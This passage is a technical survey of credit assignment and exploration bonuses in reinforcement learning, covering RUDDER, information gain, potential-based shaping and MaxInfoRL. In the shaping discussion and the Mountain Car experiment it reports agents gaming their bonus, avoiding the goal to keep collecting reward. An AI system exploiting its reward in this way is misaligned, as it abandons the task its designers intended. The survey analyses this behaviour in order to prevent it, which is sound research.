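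A policy-gradient agent follows the average effect of each action on the return under its current policy. For a random policy with N = 10, moving right from the first cell carries a penalty of 0.001. Reaching the reward then takes nine more right moves, so the first move adds 1/512, or about 0.002, to the expected return. The exact gradient therefore points right, and an agent that goes left does so because of sampling error. With N = 30, the penalty is about 0.0003 and the gain is about two billionths. Even the exact gradient in the first cell points left, so averaging over more episodes does not help. The gradient's direction changes when N increases from 11 to 12 rows.

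In RiverSwim, another test that Störck and colleagues describe, the distraction is a small positive reward, like the consolation prize in the five-cell column. Six states lie along a river. Swimming left, with the current, always works and gives a reward of 5 at the left end. Swimming right gives a reward of 10,000 at the right end, but in midstream it moves the agent right only 35% of the time. An agent that always swims left collects 1,000 in a 200-step episode. An agent that acts at random moves right on 17.5% of its midstream steps and left on at least half of them, so it has little chance of discovering the reward at the right end, which is worth as much each time as ten episodes of swimming left.

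### How a late reward travels back

Delay causes trouble even if the agent earns the reward in every episode. Suppose it always passes through four states, A, B, C and D, and receives a reward of 1 on leaving D. Without discounting, every state has a true value of 1. All estimates start at zero, and the learning rate η is 0.1. Temporal-difference learning moves each estimate a tenth of the way towards the estimate for the next state:

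| After episode | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0037 | 0.0523 | 0.3439 |
| 37 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Monte Carlo estimation moves every estimate directly towards the return. All four estimates are at 0.1 after one episode and pass 0.5 in the seventh, so state A's estimate reaches that level 30 episodes sooner.

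This advantage can disappear if the return is noisy. Suppose B, C and D each randomly add 1 to the final reward or subtract 1. The return from A then has a variance of 3, which would rise to 20 with 20 such states. Monte Carlo estimation includes all of this noise in its updates to the estimate for A, although nothing the agent did in A caused it. Temporal-difference learning includes much less, because it moves the estimate for A towards the stored estimate for B.

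### What the theorems establish

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, prove a result about each method.

In temporal-difference learning, if all values start at zero, the only reward comes at the end, and the learning rate η is below 1, the value of an action i steps before the last one cannot change until i episodes after the first rewarded episode. Its first change is then η^(i+1) times the reward. In the example, A is three steps before D, so its first change is 0.1⁴ = 0.0001. Eligibility traces pass part of each update straight back to earlier steps, but this part also shrinks exponentially. An action k steps back receives a share of (γλ)^k, where λ sets the trade-off between bias and variance. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the share is 35% after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty.

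Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that temporal-difference learning needs exponentially many updates to correct its bias. The theorem does not show this, because it gives only the size of the first correction. Later corrections are larger, since by then the estimates further along have grown. In a chain of 20 states, the first correction to the first state is 10⁻²⁰, yet its value is halfway to the truth after just under 200 episodes. With a fixed learning rate, a fixed path and a reward without noise, the time to get halfway is roughly the number of states divided by η. (Arjona-Medina and colleagues cite a less favourable earlier result for a fixed path, "superquadratic" growth, but they treat this case as separate from the exponential one.)

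The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain if the learning rate is 1/n at the nth update. Each estimate is then the plain average of all its targets so far, so the early targets, which were zero or close to it, count as much as later ones. The estimate for the first state takes about 9,000 episodes to get halfway to its correct value in a chain of 10 states, and about 200 million in a chain of 20.

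In Monte Carlo estimation, randomness late in an episode adds to the variance of the return from every earlier state that can lead to it, so many estimates can become noisy. If each state has c possible predecessors, and different states rarely share them, the number of affected states k steps back grows roughly as c^k. With c = 2, randomness at one state affects 1,024 states ten steps earlier. This exponential growth ends when few unaffected states remain. With 100 possible states per step, the total number of affected states then grows at most linearly, by up to 100 per further step back.

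Arjona-Medina and colleagues found that, in a grid world with delays of 5 to 30 steps, the number of high-variance estimates rose exponentially with the delay. Learning time need not rise exponentially too, because an agent only needs good estimates for the decisions it has to make.

### Paying for changes in the prediction

The paper introduces RUDDER, a method that moves the reward to the steps that led to it. A neural network with memory learns from completed episodes to predict the final return based on the episode so far. The reward for each step is then the change in this prediction.

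Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of an agent that must pick up a key to enter a treasure room. Suppose the treasure is worth 1, and the agent reaches it in 20% of all episodes and in 60% of those in which it picks up the key. The agent receives 0.2 at the start of the episode, 0.4 for picking up the key, and 0.4 for opening the door. If it picks up the key but never finds the door, it later loses 0.6, so the total is zero. The reward for picking up the key is 0.4 in both cases, so the agent can learn what the key is worth by averaging that immediate reward, instead of waiting for the value of the treasure to pass back through every state in between. Chance events after the pickup affect only later rewards, so they no longer add noise to the estimate for the key.

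This redistribution leaves the best policies unchanged because the redistributed rewards in each episode add up to the original return, so every policy keeps its expected return. If the predictions are wrong, a final reward makes up the difference between the total and the original return. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) describes a version in which the rewards only approximately match the return, so the guarantee is also approximate.

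The guarantee also assumes no discounting. With γ = 0.9, moving a reward ten steps earlier multiplies its weight by almost three, which can change which policy is best. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) criticises discounting for reducing the credit given to early actions, however much they mattered. The paper proposes placing rewards according to a graph of which events explain which others.

An agent may fail to find the best policy even if redistribution leaves that policy unchanged. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that convergence to an optimal policy is difficult to prove because learning can settle at stable points that are not optimal. They also warn that redistribution can create spurious rewards. If the network wrongly credits an action, the agent receives that reward immediately, but the correcting reward arrives only at the end of the episode.

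The redistributed reward is the extrinsic reward with different timing, so it is not an intrinsic reward in the sense used here, even though the agent computes it with its own model.

### RUDDER in experiments

One of the experiments, called The Choice, isolates the noise problem. The agent's first action determines whether it receives a bonus at the end of the episode. After that it moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states, whatever it does, and its visits to charged states raise or lower the final reward by amounts that cancel out on average. The table shows the average number of episodes, over 100 trials, before the agent reliably chose the better first action. (The paper's own caption for these figures names a different task, a grid world.)

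| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly depends on the delay, while Monte Carlo's grows roughly in proportion to it, reaching 73,243 episodes at a delay of 50. This growth is expected from the set-up because each extra step adds an independent random visit. The variance of the return therefore grows in proportion to the delay, and so does the number of episodes needed to average out the noise.

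Q-learning is the slowest, but its learning time grows roughly as the delay to the power 1.4, not exponentially. It rises by a factor of 2.6 between delays of 10 and 20. If it kept rising by that factor every ten steps, it would reach about 1.15 million episodes at a delay of 40, but the measured figure is 466,531. These figures do not support the claim by Arjona-Medina and colleagues that RUDDER is exponentially faster than Q-learning in this task. They are compatible with the theorem, which only concerns the first correction. The agent also does not need accurate values here, because it only has to rank two actions correctly.

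The spread in learning time between trials shows the difference between bias and variance. At a delay of 20, the standard deviation of the learning time was 1.4% of the mean for Q-learning, 84% for Monte Carlo and 72% for RUDDER. Q-learning was slow in every trial, while Monte Carlo was sometimes quick and sometimes very slow. By redistributing reward, RUDDER learned much faster than either, but its learning time varied almost as much as Monte Carlo's relative to the mean.

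The Trace-Back task combines delay with early misdirection. The correct pair of opening moves gives a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end of the episode, while any other pair gives 50 immediately and nothing later. The correct pair is therefore better by 50 overall, but it looks worse by 100 until the agent connects it with the final reward. At a delay of 20, RUDDER needed about 1,100 episodes and Q-learning with traces about 187,000. The best of nine variants of reward shaping, which adds rewards based on an estimate of how promising each state is, needed about 36,000. Here, too, Q-learning's learning time grew polynomially, roughly quadrupling as the delay doubled from 10 to 20.

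The benefits were smaller on Atari games. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and compared final scores on 52 games with three random seeds each. PPO scored higher with RUDDER on 29 games and lower on 23, a split that could easily arise by chance. They report considerable gains on Bowling, Solaris, Venture and Seaquest, which they had selected because the rewards are delayed.

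### When a late reward costs little

More recent theory suggests that the cost of delay depends heavily on the learning method and on how much information the final reward contains. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that receive a single reward at the end of each episode. Their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of episodes of order

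C d H³ / ε²

up to logarithmic factors. H is the length of an episode, and d measures how many candidate reward and value functions the agent has to choose between. C, the coverability, measures how well one fixed mix of experience can cover everything that any policy might visit. In DeepSea it is at most 2N, because each row has N cells with two actions each. Nothing in the bound is exponential in the delay.

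The result requires the candidate functions to include good approximations of the true ones, and the value functions to meet a further technical condition. The algorithm also requires a lot of computation, because in each round it searches for the most optimistic explanation that fits the data. The result shows that late rewards do not make the difficulties of ordinary temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning unavoidable, but it does not make those methods faster.

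Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step problem in which the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of parameters in the reward function if the reward comes only at the end of the episode. With a reward after each step, roughly the square of the number of parameters is enough. The difference arises because the end-of-episode reward gives only the combined result, which does not show what each step contributed. Delay is not the cause, since the problem has only two steps.

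Chen and colleagues also show that fitting a reward model to the final rewards first and then exploring on the basis of that model can trap the agent in a region where it never collects the data that would correct the model. In the worst case, no number of episodes is enough. Their example does not cover RUDDER, but it is a reason for caution about methods like it, because RUDDER also fits a predictor first and then learns from its output.

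Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, ask how much it helps to divide an episode into m equal segments and give feedback after each. If the feedback is the sum of the rewards in the segment, they find that more segments barely help, because a good algorithm can work out the individual rewards from the totals. If the feedback is a thumbs up or down, more segments help a great deal. Their bound on regret contains the factor

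exp(H r_max / 2m)

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step. If H r_max is 10, this factor is 148 for a single verdict per episode and 2.7 for five.

A single verdict on a long episode saturates when the total reward is high. In the model, an episode with a total reward of 10 gets a thumbs up 99.995% of the time and one with a total of 8 gets it 99.97% of the time, so their verdicts barely differ. If each episode is split evenly into five segments, each segment gets a thumbs up 88% of the time in the first episode and 83% in the second, a difference that is much easier to detect.

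Better feedback during the episode requires more computation, however. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies RUDDER's condition for an ideal redistribution to language models that reason step by step. Estimating the expected reward directly would mean sampling continuations from every segment, which is too slow for training unless the designer uses fewer, longer segments.

### Before the first reward

Redistribution cannot help until the agent has had some success. In DeepSea, a network trained only on failed episodes learns that each move to the right lowers the return by 0.01/N, which is true in those episodes, so the redistributed reward contains the same misleading penalties. RUDDER stores episodes with surprising rewards and trains on them more often, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues suggest adding demonstrations by human experts. Replaying stored episodes helps the agent learn more from a rare success,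 but without demonstrations it still has to find the first one by itself.

An exploration bonus can work from the first episode. An agent that remembers the result of every move and always heads for one it has not tried will try at least one new move per episode. DeepSea with 30 rows has 465 reachable cells and 930 possible moves, so this agent finds the treasure within 930 episodes, against about a billion for random play. Osband and colleagues show that an agent can do better if it knows the layout and assumes that the corner holds treasure until it has looked. It needs at most N episodes, because in each one it learns which action moves it right in at least one more cell on the diagonal.

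The agent also has to plan for what it will learn later. Osband and colleagues consider an agent that values only the information from its next move. Once it knows which action means "right" in the first cell, repeating that action brings a penalty and no new information, so it goes left and is unlikely ever to find the treasure. A bonus therefore works in DeepSea only if the agent includes future bonuses in its value estimates. Those bonuses are then subject to the same delay as any other reward. If the nearest untried move is 20 steps away, one-step temporal-difference learning must pass its bonus back through 20 estimates before it affects the first choice.

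The method of Störck and colleagues repeatedly picks states at random and pulls their value estimates towards a high baseline. States that the agent has never visited then look attractive without the agent first having to collect a bonus there. But the method has to generate valid states to pick from, which is easy in a grid and difficult when states are camera images.

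## Mathematical results on information gain as a reward

An exploration bonus can guide an agent before it finds its first reward. Visit counts and prediction errors only roughly indicate how much there is to learn, while information gain measures it directly. Statisticians have long used information gain to choose experiments, and much of the theory of exploration builds on their work.

### Separating ignorance from randomness

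Let f be the unknown environment, meaning the rule that produces the next state s′ from the current state s and action a. Let D be the data the agent has collected so far. The information gain from taking action a in state s is

I = H(s′ | s, a, D) − H(s′ | s, a, f)

Here H is entropy, the average of −log p over the possible outcomes. The first term is the surprise the agent should expect given what it knows now. The second is the surprise that would remain if it knew the environment perfectly. Subtracting the second term removes the surprise caused by randomness in the environment and leaves only what comes from the agent's ignorance.

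This quantity is the mutual information between the next state and the environment. As Aubret and colleagues note, mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the average change in the agent's belief about the environment, from before the observation (the prior) to after it (the posterior):

I = E[ KL( p(f | D, s, a, s′) ‖ p(f | D) ) ]

Suppose the agent flips a coin and at first considers every probability of heads, θ, equally likely. Heads and tails are then equally likely under its belief, so its expected surprise is log 2, or 0.693. If the agent knew θ, its expected surprise would be 0.5 when averaged over all values of θ. The information gain is the difference, 0.193. The second formula gives the same answer. A head changes the density of the agent's belief from 1 to 2θ, and the KL divergence of the new density from the old is log 2 − ½ = 0.193.

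Now suppose that the coin is fair and that half of the flips so far have come up heads:

| Flips so far | Expected surprise at next flip | Information gain from next flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 0.0005 |

When an agent repeatedly flips a fair coin, a bonus for surprise stays at 0.693 per flip. Information gain falls roughly as 1/(2n), where n is the number of flips, because the agent has less and less left to learn about the coin.

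Information gain still rewards useless knowledge. In a room with a thousand untested coins, the first flip of each coin gives a reward of 0.193, even if none of the coins is relevant to the task. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, therefore separate information from its value, which they define as how much it increases the return that an ideal agent could expect. Information about the irrelevant coins has no value under this definition.

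### The Gaussian case

For a continuous quantity, such as a robot's position, suppose the next state is f(s, a) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². The agent's belief about f(s, a) is also Gaussian, with variance v, so its prediction of the next state has variance v + σ². A Gaussian with variance x has entropy ½ log(2πe x), which gives

I = ½ log(2πe(v + σ²)) − ½ log(2πe σ²) = ½ log(1 + v/σ²)

If σ² = 1 and the model variance v starts at 4, each observation adds 1/σ² = 1 to 1/v, so v = 1/(¼ + k) after k observations.

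| Observations so far | Model variance v | Expected squared prediction error | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 0.805 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.294 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 1.098 | 0.047 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1.010 | 0.005 |

The prediction error levels off at the noise variance, while the information gain keeps falling towards zero. Noise also lowers the gain from the start, because a noisy measurement reveals less. With σ² = 100, the first observation yields only 0.020. The low reward keeps the agent away from noisy distractions, but it can also lead the agent to neglect a noisy part of the environment that matters for the task.

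Papers disagree about the factor ½. Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, prove an upper bound for a whole episode, in which v_j is the model variance for the j-th component of the state:

I ≤ ½ Σ_t Σ_j log(1 + v_j(s_t, a_t)/σ²)

Each of the proof's two steps can make the bound larger than the true gain. First, a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same variance, so any other belief yields a smaller gain. Second, adding up separate terms ignores overlap between observations. In the example above, the sum for two visits to the same place in one episode is 2 × 0.805 = 1.61, but the true gain is 0.805 + 0.294 = 1.10. The paper's exploration algorithm, OPAX, maximises this sum without the ½. This doubles every reward, but it doesn't change the ranking of policies because OPAX has no other reward.

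Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MAXINFORL*, also leave out the ½ but state that the bound is exact for Gaussian beliefs. For such beliefs, it is actually at least twice the true gain. It remains a valid upper bound, but an agent that adds it to an extrinsic reward has in effect doubled β. Their algorithm, MaxInfoRL, tunes this weight automatically, so the missing ½ matters mainly to someone who copies a fixed β from one paper to another.

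### Estimating the gain from disagreement

An ordinary neural network does not output its model variance, v. The usual estimate of v is the variance of predictions across an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights and learn from the agent's data. If five networks predict 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the variance is 0.02. With a noise variance of 0.1, the estimated information gain is ½ log 1.2 ≈ 0.09.

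Other methods follow the second definition and measure how much the model changes. Latyshev and Panov list examples that compare the model's predictions before and after an update, or track the fall in its error over several steps. These measures can only be computed after the observation, whereas an ensemble can also score actions the agent has not yet taken.

An ensemble fails if its members make the same mistake, and networks with the same design and data may extrapolate in the same way. If all five predict 1.0 in an unfamiliar state where the truth is 3.0, the estimated gain is zero in a place the agent should visit. The theory rules this out by assuming calibration, which means that, with high probability, the truth lies within a known multiple of √v of the prediction everywhere. Gaussian processes, statistical models that calculate v from the similarity between data points, meet this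 condition for a broad class of functions, but for neural networks it is an assumption.

The opposite failure occurs when the networks disagree where there is little to learn. With little data, each network may fit the noise differently, and the agent earns a reward for this until more data average the noise out. Comparing predictions for whole trajectories is riskier than comparing single steps. In the OPAX paper, Sukhija and colleagues point out that trajectories can also diverge because of noise or near an unstable balance point. For example, if the predictions of two models of an upright pendulum differ by 0.001 and the difference doubles at every step, it grows to about 1 after ten steps, even though the models almost agree about the physics.

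### Bounding the number of costly mistakes

Count-based bonuses bound how often the agent makes a serious mistake. The argument is simplest for an agent that repeatedly chooses between actions with random rewards between 0 and 1. The agent estimates the mean reward of each action, adds β/√n for an action it has tried n times, and picks the action with the highest total. If β is large enough that every estimate stays within β/√n of the truth, the total for the best action never falls below that action's true mean.

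Now suppose the agent picks an action whose true mean is lower by Δ. Its estimate is at most β/√n too high, and the bonus adds another β/√n. The action can therefore win only if 2β/√n ≥ Δ, which means

n ≤ 4β²/Δ²

For two actions and 10,000 tries, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on sampling error) shows that β = 2.6 is enough with 95% probability. If the means differ by 0.1, the agent picks the worse action at most about 2,700 times.

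In tasks with many steps, the bonus must also cover errors in the estimated transitions, and the agent must include future bonuses in its value estimates. The number of steps on which its policy is clearly worse than the best policy then grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions, the effective length of the task and the precision required. This bound assumes a finite set of states, bounded rewards whose errors average to zero, and a β large enough to cover the sampling error. Random exploration, by comparison, needs exponentially many episodes in DeepSea.

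### Guarantees for model uncertainty

OPAX ignores the extrinsic reward and tries to learn how the environment behaves wherever the agent can go. Before each episode, it plans the route with the highest estimated information gain under the most favourable dynamics that are compatible with the data. Sukhija and colleagues consider the largest model variance that any policy would still meet on its path after N episodes of T steps. On average over the noise, they prove that this is at most of order

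c_N T^(3/2) √(Γ_N / N)

The factor c_N is the width of the model's confidence intervals, and Γ_N is the most information that N episodes could provide. For many smooth functions, Γ_N grows only as a power of log N, so the bound tends to zero. The theorem assumes Gaussian noise of known variance, dynamics that are smooth in a specified sense, and a planner that finds the best route. For a wider class of noise, c_N becomes c_N^T, so the bound can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

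*SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) adds the extrinsic reward back. The agent plans with its average model of the environment and maximises r_ext + β√v, where √v becomes the length of the vector of standard deviations if the state has several components. The main step of the proof shows that a policy's true return exceeds its predicted return by at most an amount proportional to the model uncertainty along its path. If β is large enough, the bonus covers this amount, so the agent never underestimates a policy's return. The same optimism limits mistakes in the example with two actions.

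Over N episodes, the total return the agent loses compared with the best policy is at most of order Γ_N^(3/2) √N. Apart from the slowly growing Γ_N, the bound on the average loss per episode falls as 1/√N. The theorem assumes smooth dynamics and Gaussian noise. It also assumes that the agent knows the reward function, so it does not cover noisy rewards. In practice, Sukhija and colleagues tune β instead of using the value from the proof.

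The SOMBRL bonus, √v, also differs from information gain, which matters when β is fixed. With σ² = 1, √v falls roughly as 1/√n, like a count-based bonus, whereas information gain falls as 1/(2n). After 100 observations, the agent's estimate is typically off by about 0.1, but the information gain is only 0.005. With information gain as the bonus, a β large enough to cover the agent's errors early on is therefore too small later. The guarantee for √v does not automatically extend to an agent that adds information gain to its reward.

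Sukhija and colleagues prove a separate result for a simplified form of MaxInfoRL, in which the agent makes one decision at a time and observes its reward. The agent usually picks the option with the highest estimated reward, but sometimes picks the one it is most uncertain about, with a probability that falls over time. With the best schedule for that probability, its total loss over T rounds grows no faster than Γ_T T^(2/3), which is slower than T if Γ_T grows only logarithmically. The theorem allows for noisy rewards, as long as the errors average to zero. They leave tasks with many steps to future work.

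### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

A large bonus can change which policy is best, as it did for the agent that shuttled between two cells instead of entering the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a type of bonus that never does this. The designer gives each state a number φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

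F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses are

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … = γ^T φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

The middle terms cancel. If φ is zero in every final state, only −φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of an endless task with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, because γ^T φ(s_T) shrinks to zero. The agent's actions cannot change its starting state, so the bonus shifts the return of every policy by the same amount. From any later state, the bonus changes Q(s,a) to Q(s,a) − φ(s), which leaves the order of the actions unchanged.

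In the five-cell column, let the potentials of the three middle cells be 1, 2 and 3 from the top, with γ = 0.9. Moving down from cell 2 gives a bonus of 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, but moving back up gives −1.2, so going back and forth loses reward. From cell 1, leaving by the top gives a bonus of −1. Walking down to the goal gives 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.81 × 3, which is also −1, so the choice between them still depends on the extrinsic reward. If the designer had given a bonus of 0.7 for each downward move and no penalty for moving back up, the agent could have collected bonuses forever.

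Ng and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other form of bonus has this guarantee.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, although a designer who knew these values would not need learning. In the column with a consolation prize of 0.1 at the top, these potentials are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Moving down from cell 1 then gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, while leaving by the top gives 0.1 − 0.81 = −0.71. The immediate reward now ranks the actions correctly, so the early misdirection disappears.

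The guarantee also limits how much such a bonus can help. Since φ(s) does not depend on the action, the bonus leaves the exact policy gradient unchanged. In DeepSea with 30 rows, the exact gradient for a random policy favours moving left in the first cell, and no potential over states can change that. Q-learning can benefit, because adding the bonus is equivalent to starting each estimate Q(s,a) at φ(s) instead of zero. But a bonus can correct a misleading policy gradient only if the guarantee does not hold for at least part of training.

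### Bonuses that shrink with experience

Information gain does not fit this form because it falls as the agent learns, whereas φ(s) is fixed. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that intrinsic rewards in general may not follow the potential-based form and so may change the best policy. A bonus that depends on everything the agent has seen also breaks a more basic assumption of the usual theory, that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

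Lidayan and colleagues solve this by treating the agent's whole history, h, as part of the state, so the potential φ(h) can depend on what the agent knows. If φ(h) is minus the entropy of the agent's belief about the environment and γ = 1, the change in potential equals the reduction in the agent's uncertainty.

The bonuses still add up to the final potential minus the initial one, but the final potential now depends on how much the agent has learned. A policy that learns more earns a larger total bonus, so the bonus can change which policy is best early in training. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this effect fades if the potential never falls and has an upper limit, because its remaining increases must eventually become very small. From some point on, the best policy with the bonus is almost as good for the task as the best policy without it. The theorem doesn't establish when that point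 comes or whether the agent will find the policy.

They give information gain as a natural example, but it may violate both conditions. In the Gaussian example, the total gain from n observations is ½ log(1 + 4n), which has no upper limit. The agent's certainty can also fall. Suppose it is 90% sure that a coin lands heads nine times out of ten, and assigns the other 10% to the coin landing tails nine times out of ten. A single tail reduces its confidence to 50% and raises the entropy of its belief from 0.325 to 0.693. Entropy never rises in expectation, but it rises after this observation, which lowers the potential. An information-gain bonus may still be harmless in the long run, because the gain per observation tends to zero in these examples, but the theorem does not prove this.

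An experiment in the same paper shows the trade-off between guidance and safety. In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must first back up the opposite slope to build enough speed to reach the goal. The researchers trained PPO agents with different bonuses, ten runs for each. Agents that earned a bonus for their distance from the lowest point learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. An ordinary potential based on that distance neither harmed nor helped, as the argument about policy gradients would suggest. Agents given a potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training learned to reach the goal sooner and did not exploit the bonus.

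For episodic tasks, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) converts an arbitrary bonus into a form that preserves the best policies. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the idea as waiting until the last step and then subtracting all the intrinsic reward the agent has accumulated. Without discounting, an agent that has earned 3 in bonuses loses 3 at the end. Lidayan and colleagues object that this is inappropriate for a bonus that measures the value of information, because what the agent learned can still help it in later episodes. The final correction is also a delayed reward, so it brings the usual credit-assignment problems.

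### Which reward faults a bonus can address

The formula for the information gain from the agent's next action, ½ log(1 + v/σ²), has no extrinsic reward term. The model variance v depends on the states and actions the agent has observed, and σ² is the variance of the transition noise. Reward noise therefore cannot corrupt this bonus directly, but it can affect it indirectly by changing the policy and so the data the agent collects. In some environments the reward is also part of the state, as when a game shows its score on the screen, and the model must then predict the reward noise too.

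However, even a clean bonus does not correct errors in the extrinsic reward. The agent learns from r_ext + β r_int, so any error in r_ext carries over in full to the sum. The bonus can help only by changing which data the agent collects. This helps with sampling error, because the agent returns to neglected actions until the noise averages out. It also helps with sparse rewards and early misdirection, because the agent explores beyond the small rewards nearby. The bonus does not shorten the delay between an action and its reward, but an agent that has learned how its environment behaves can trace the effects of its actions in simulation, without more episodes.

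If the measured reward is wrong on average, more data do not correct it. With the faulty sensor in the column, the top is worth 0.5 from cell 1 and the goal only 0.486. A bonus may send the agent to the goal many times, but the visits only make its estimate of 0.486 more precise, and once the bonus has faded, the agent leaves by the top. A potential-based bonus would not change this policy either, because it preserves whichever policy is best under the measured reward. A permanent bonus of 0.02 for entering the goal would reverse the ranking, but information gain gives the agent no reason to favour the goal over the top. If the sensor were accurate and the two rewards nearly equal, a permanent bonus of this kind could just as easily reverse a correct ranking.

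MaxInfoRL's model predicts the reward as well as the next state, so its bonus also covers uncertainty about the reward. This helps if the errors in the reward average to zero, because it draws the agent to actions whose average reward is still unclear. But it also makes the bonus depend on reward noise. Noisier rewards leave the agent uncertain for longer, and a wrong estimate of the noise variance makes the bonus too large or too small.

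Modelling the reward does not correct a systematic error in its measurement. After 1,000 exits at the top of the column, the agent estimates that the sensor fires there 50% of the time, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Its uncertainty and the bonus have both almost disappeared. The agent has learned the measured reward accurately, but nothing about how far it differs from the true reward.

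To find such an error, the agent needs a model that treats the true reward as hidden, and evidence about that reward from another source. The two mirror worlds of Everitt and colleagues have opposite true rewards but look identical to the agent. If the agent considers both equally likely, no observation changes its belief, so every action has zero information gain about the true reward. If it can also ask a human reviewer who identifies the right world 90% of the time, the first question has an information gain of 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. A bonus for learning about the true reward would therefore lead the agent to ask, though the correction itself would come from the reviewer's answers.

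## Experiments in games and simulated control

Most experiments on exploration bonuses use tasks with rare or initially misleading rewards, and few use rewards that contain errors. A bonus can help an agent find the goal in a maze where an ordinary agent never does, but across a broad set of Atari games most bonuses make little difference on average.

### Early successes on sparse tasks

*VIME* (2016) was an early attempt to use information gain in continuous control. The agent trains a Bayesian neural network to predict the next state. The network holds a probability distribution over each weight instead of a single value. The bonus for a step is the KL divergence between these distributions before and after the network learns from that step.

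Three of the tests gave a reward of +1 only for success, which meant driving a car out of a valley, swinging a pole upright or moving a simulated cheetah more than five units forward. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their actions almost never earned it. Agents with the VIME bonus reached the goal in most cases, while agents with a bonus for prediction error performed poorly. The scores are medians over ten random seeds, so they are good evidence of a better typical result. They are not evidence that the bonus reduced the spread between seeds, because if every run without the bonus fails, those runs already have the same score.

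The bonus helped less when the reward already guided the agent. It still sped up learning on most such tasks, and it kept two older algorithms from settling on poor policies for the mountain car and a double pendulum. But it was redundant for balancing a pole on a cart, where following the policy gradient already leads to the best policy.

Unlike the theory, VIME divides each bonus by a running average of recent medians, so a typical bonus stays close to β however much the agent has learned. The paper justifies this by arguing that the differences between bonuses still shrink towards zero. A constant bonus does not favour one step over another, but it can still reward the agent for taking longer if reaching the goal ends the episode.

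In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a maze of nine rooms. The agent starts in the room furthest from the goal, sees only camera images, and earns +1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. PPO without a bonus never found the goal, so it had no reward to learn from. With a bonus for prediction error, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. In a small side test on five Atari games with sparse rewards, the same bonus raised the score in four, although the researchers had not tuned its weight.

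Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone. In about 75% of 48 Atari games, these agents scored more points than an agent acting at random. In Breakout, for example, hitting bricks scores points and also creates new patterns that are harder to predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers arrange their games so that exploring leads to rewards. If so, exploration bonuses may look more effective in games than they would elsewhere, because the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards in games tend to agree. They do not always agree, and in Atlantis and Ice Hockey the agent trained on the bonus could do worse than the random one.

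### MaxInfoRL

The MaxInfoRL algorithm, which Sukhija and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, builds information gain into the rule for choosing actions. The researchers usually add it to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. MaxInfoRL chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to

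exp( [Q(s,a) + β I(s,a)] / α )

I(s,a) is the estimated information gain and α, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. With β = 0, the rule is the same as SAC's. Suppose α is 0.1 and the first of two actions has a value 0.1 higher than the second. SAC chooses the first action 73% of the time. If the second action's information gain is higher by 2 and β is 0.1, MaxInfoRL chooses the first only 27% of the time. The Q estimates also include future bonuses, which an agent needs in problems like DeepSea.

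The algorithm adjusts β during training. It keeps a lagging copy of the policy and compares the average information gain of the actions that the current policy and the copy favour. β rises if the current policy favours less informative actions than the copy does, and falls if it favours more informative ones.

This rule has less theoretical support than simpler ones. The bound on total loss applies only to the simplified, one-decision version. Sukhija and colleagues prove that learning with the rule above converges to the best policy for the reward and bonuses together, but their proof treats the bonus as a fixed reward, although it changes as the agent collects data.

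The experiments compare MaxInfoRL with plain SAC and four other ways of using an intrinsic bonus. Two of these maximise only an intrinsic reward for the first quarter of training, either model disagreement or prediction error. The third adds a normalised bonus to the task reward throughout training. The fourth, SACEIPO, tunes the weight of the bonus so that the agent does at least as well on the task as one that ignores the bonus.

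MaxInfoRL did well on all the simulated control tasks, while several baselines matched it on some and failed on others. Combined with algorithms that learn from camera images, it also reached higher scores with less data. Sukhija and colleagues believe that its scores on three simulated humanoid tasks (standing, walking and running) were the highest any algorithm without a learned planning model had reached.

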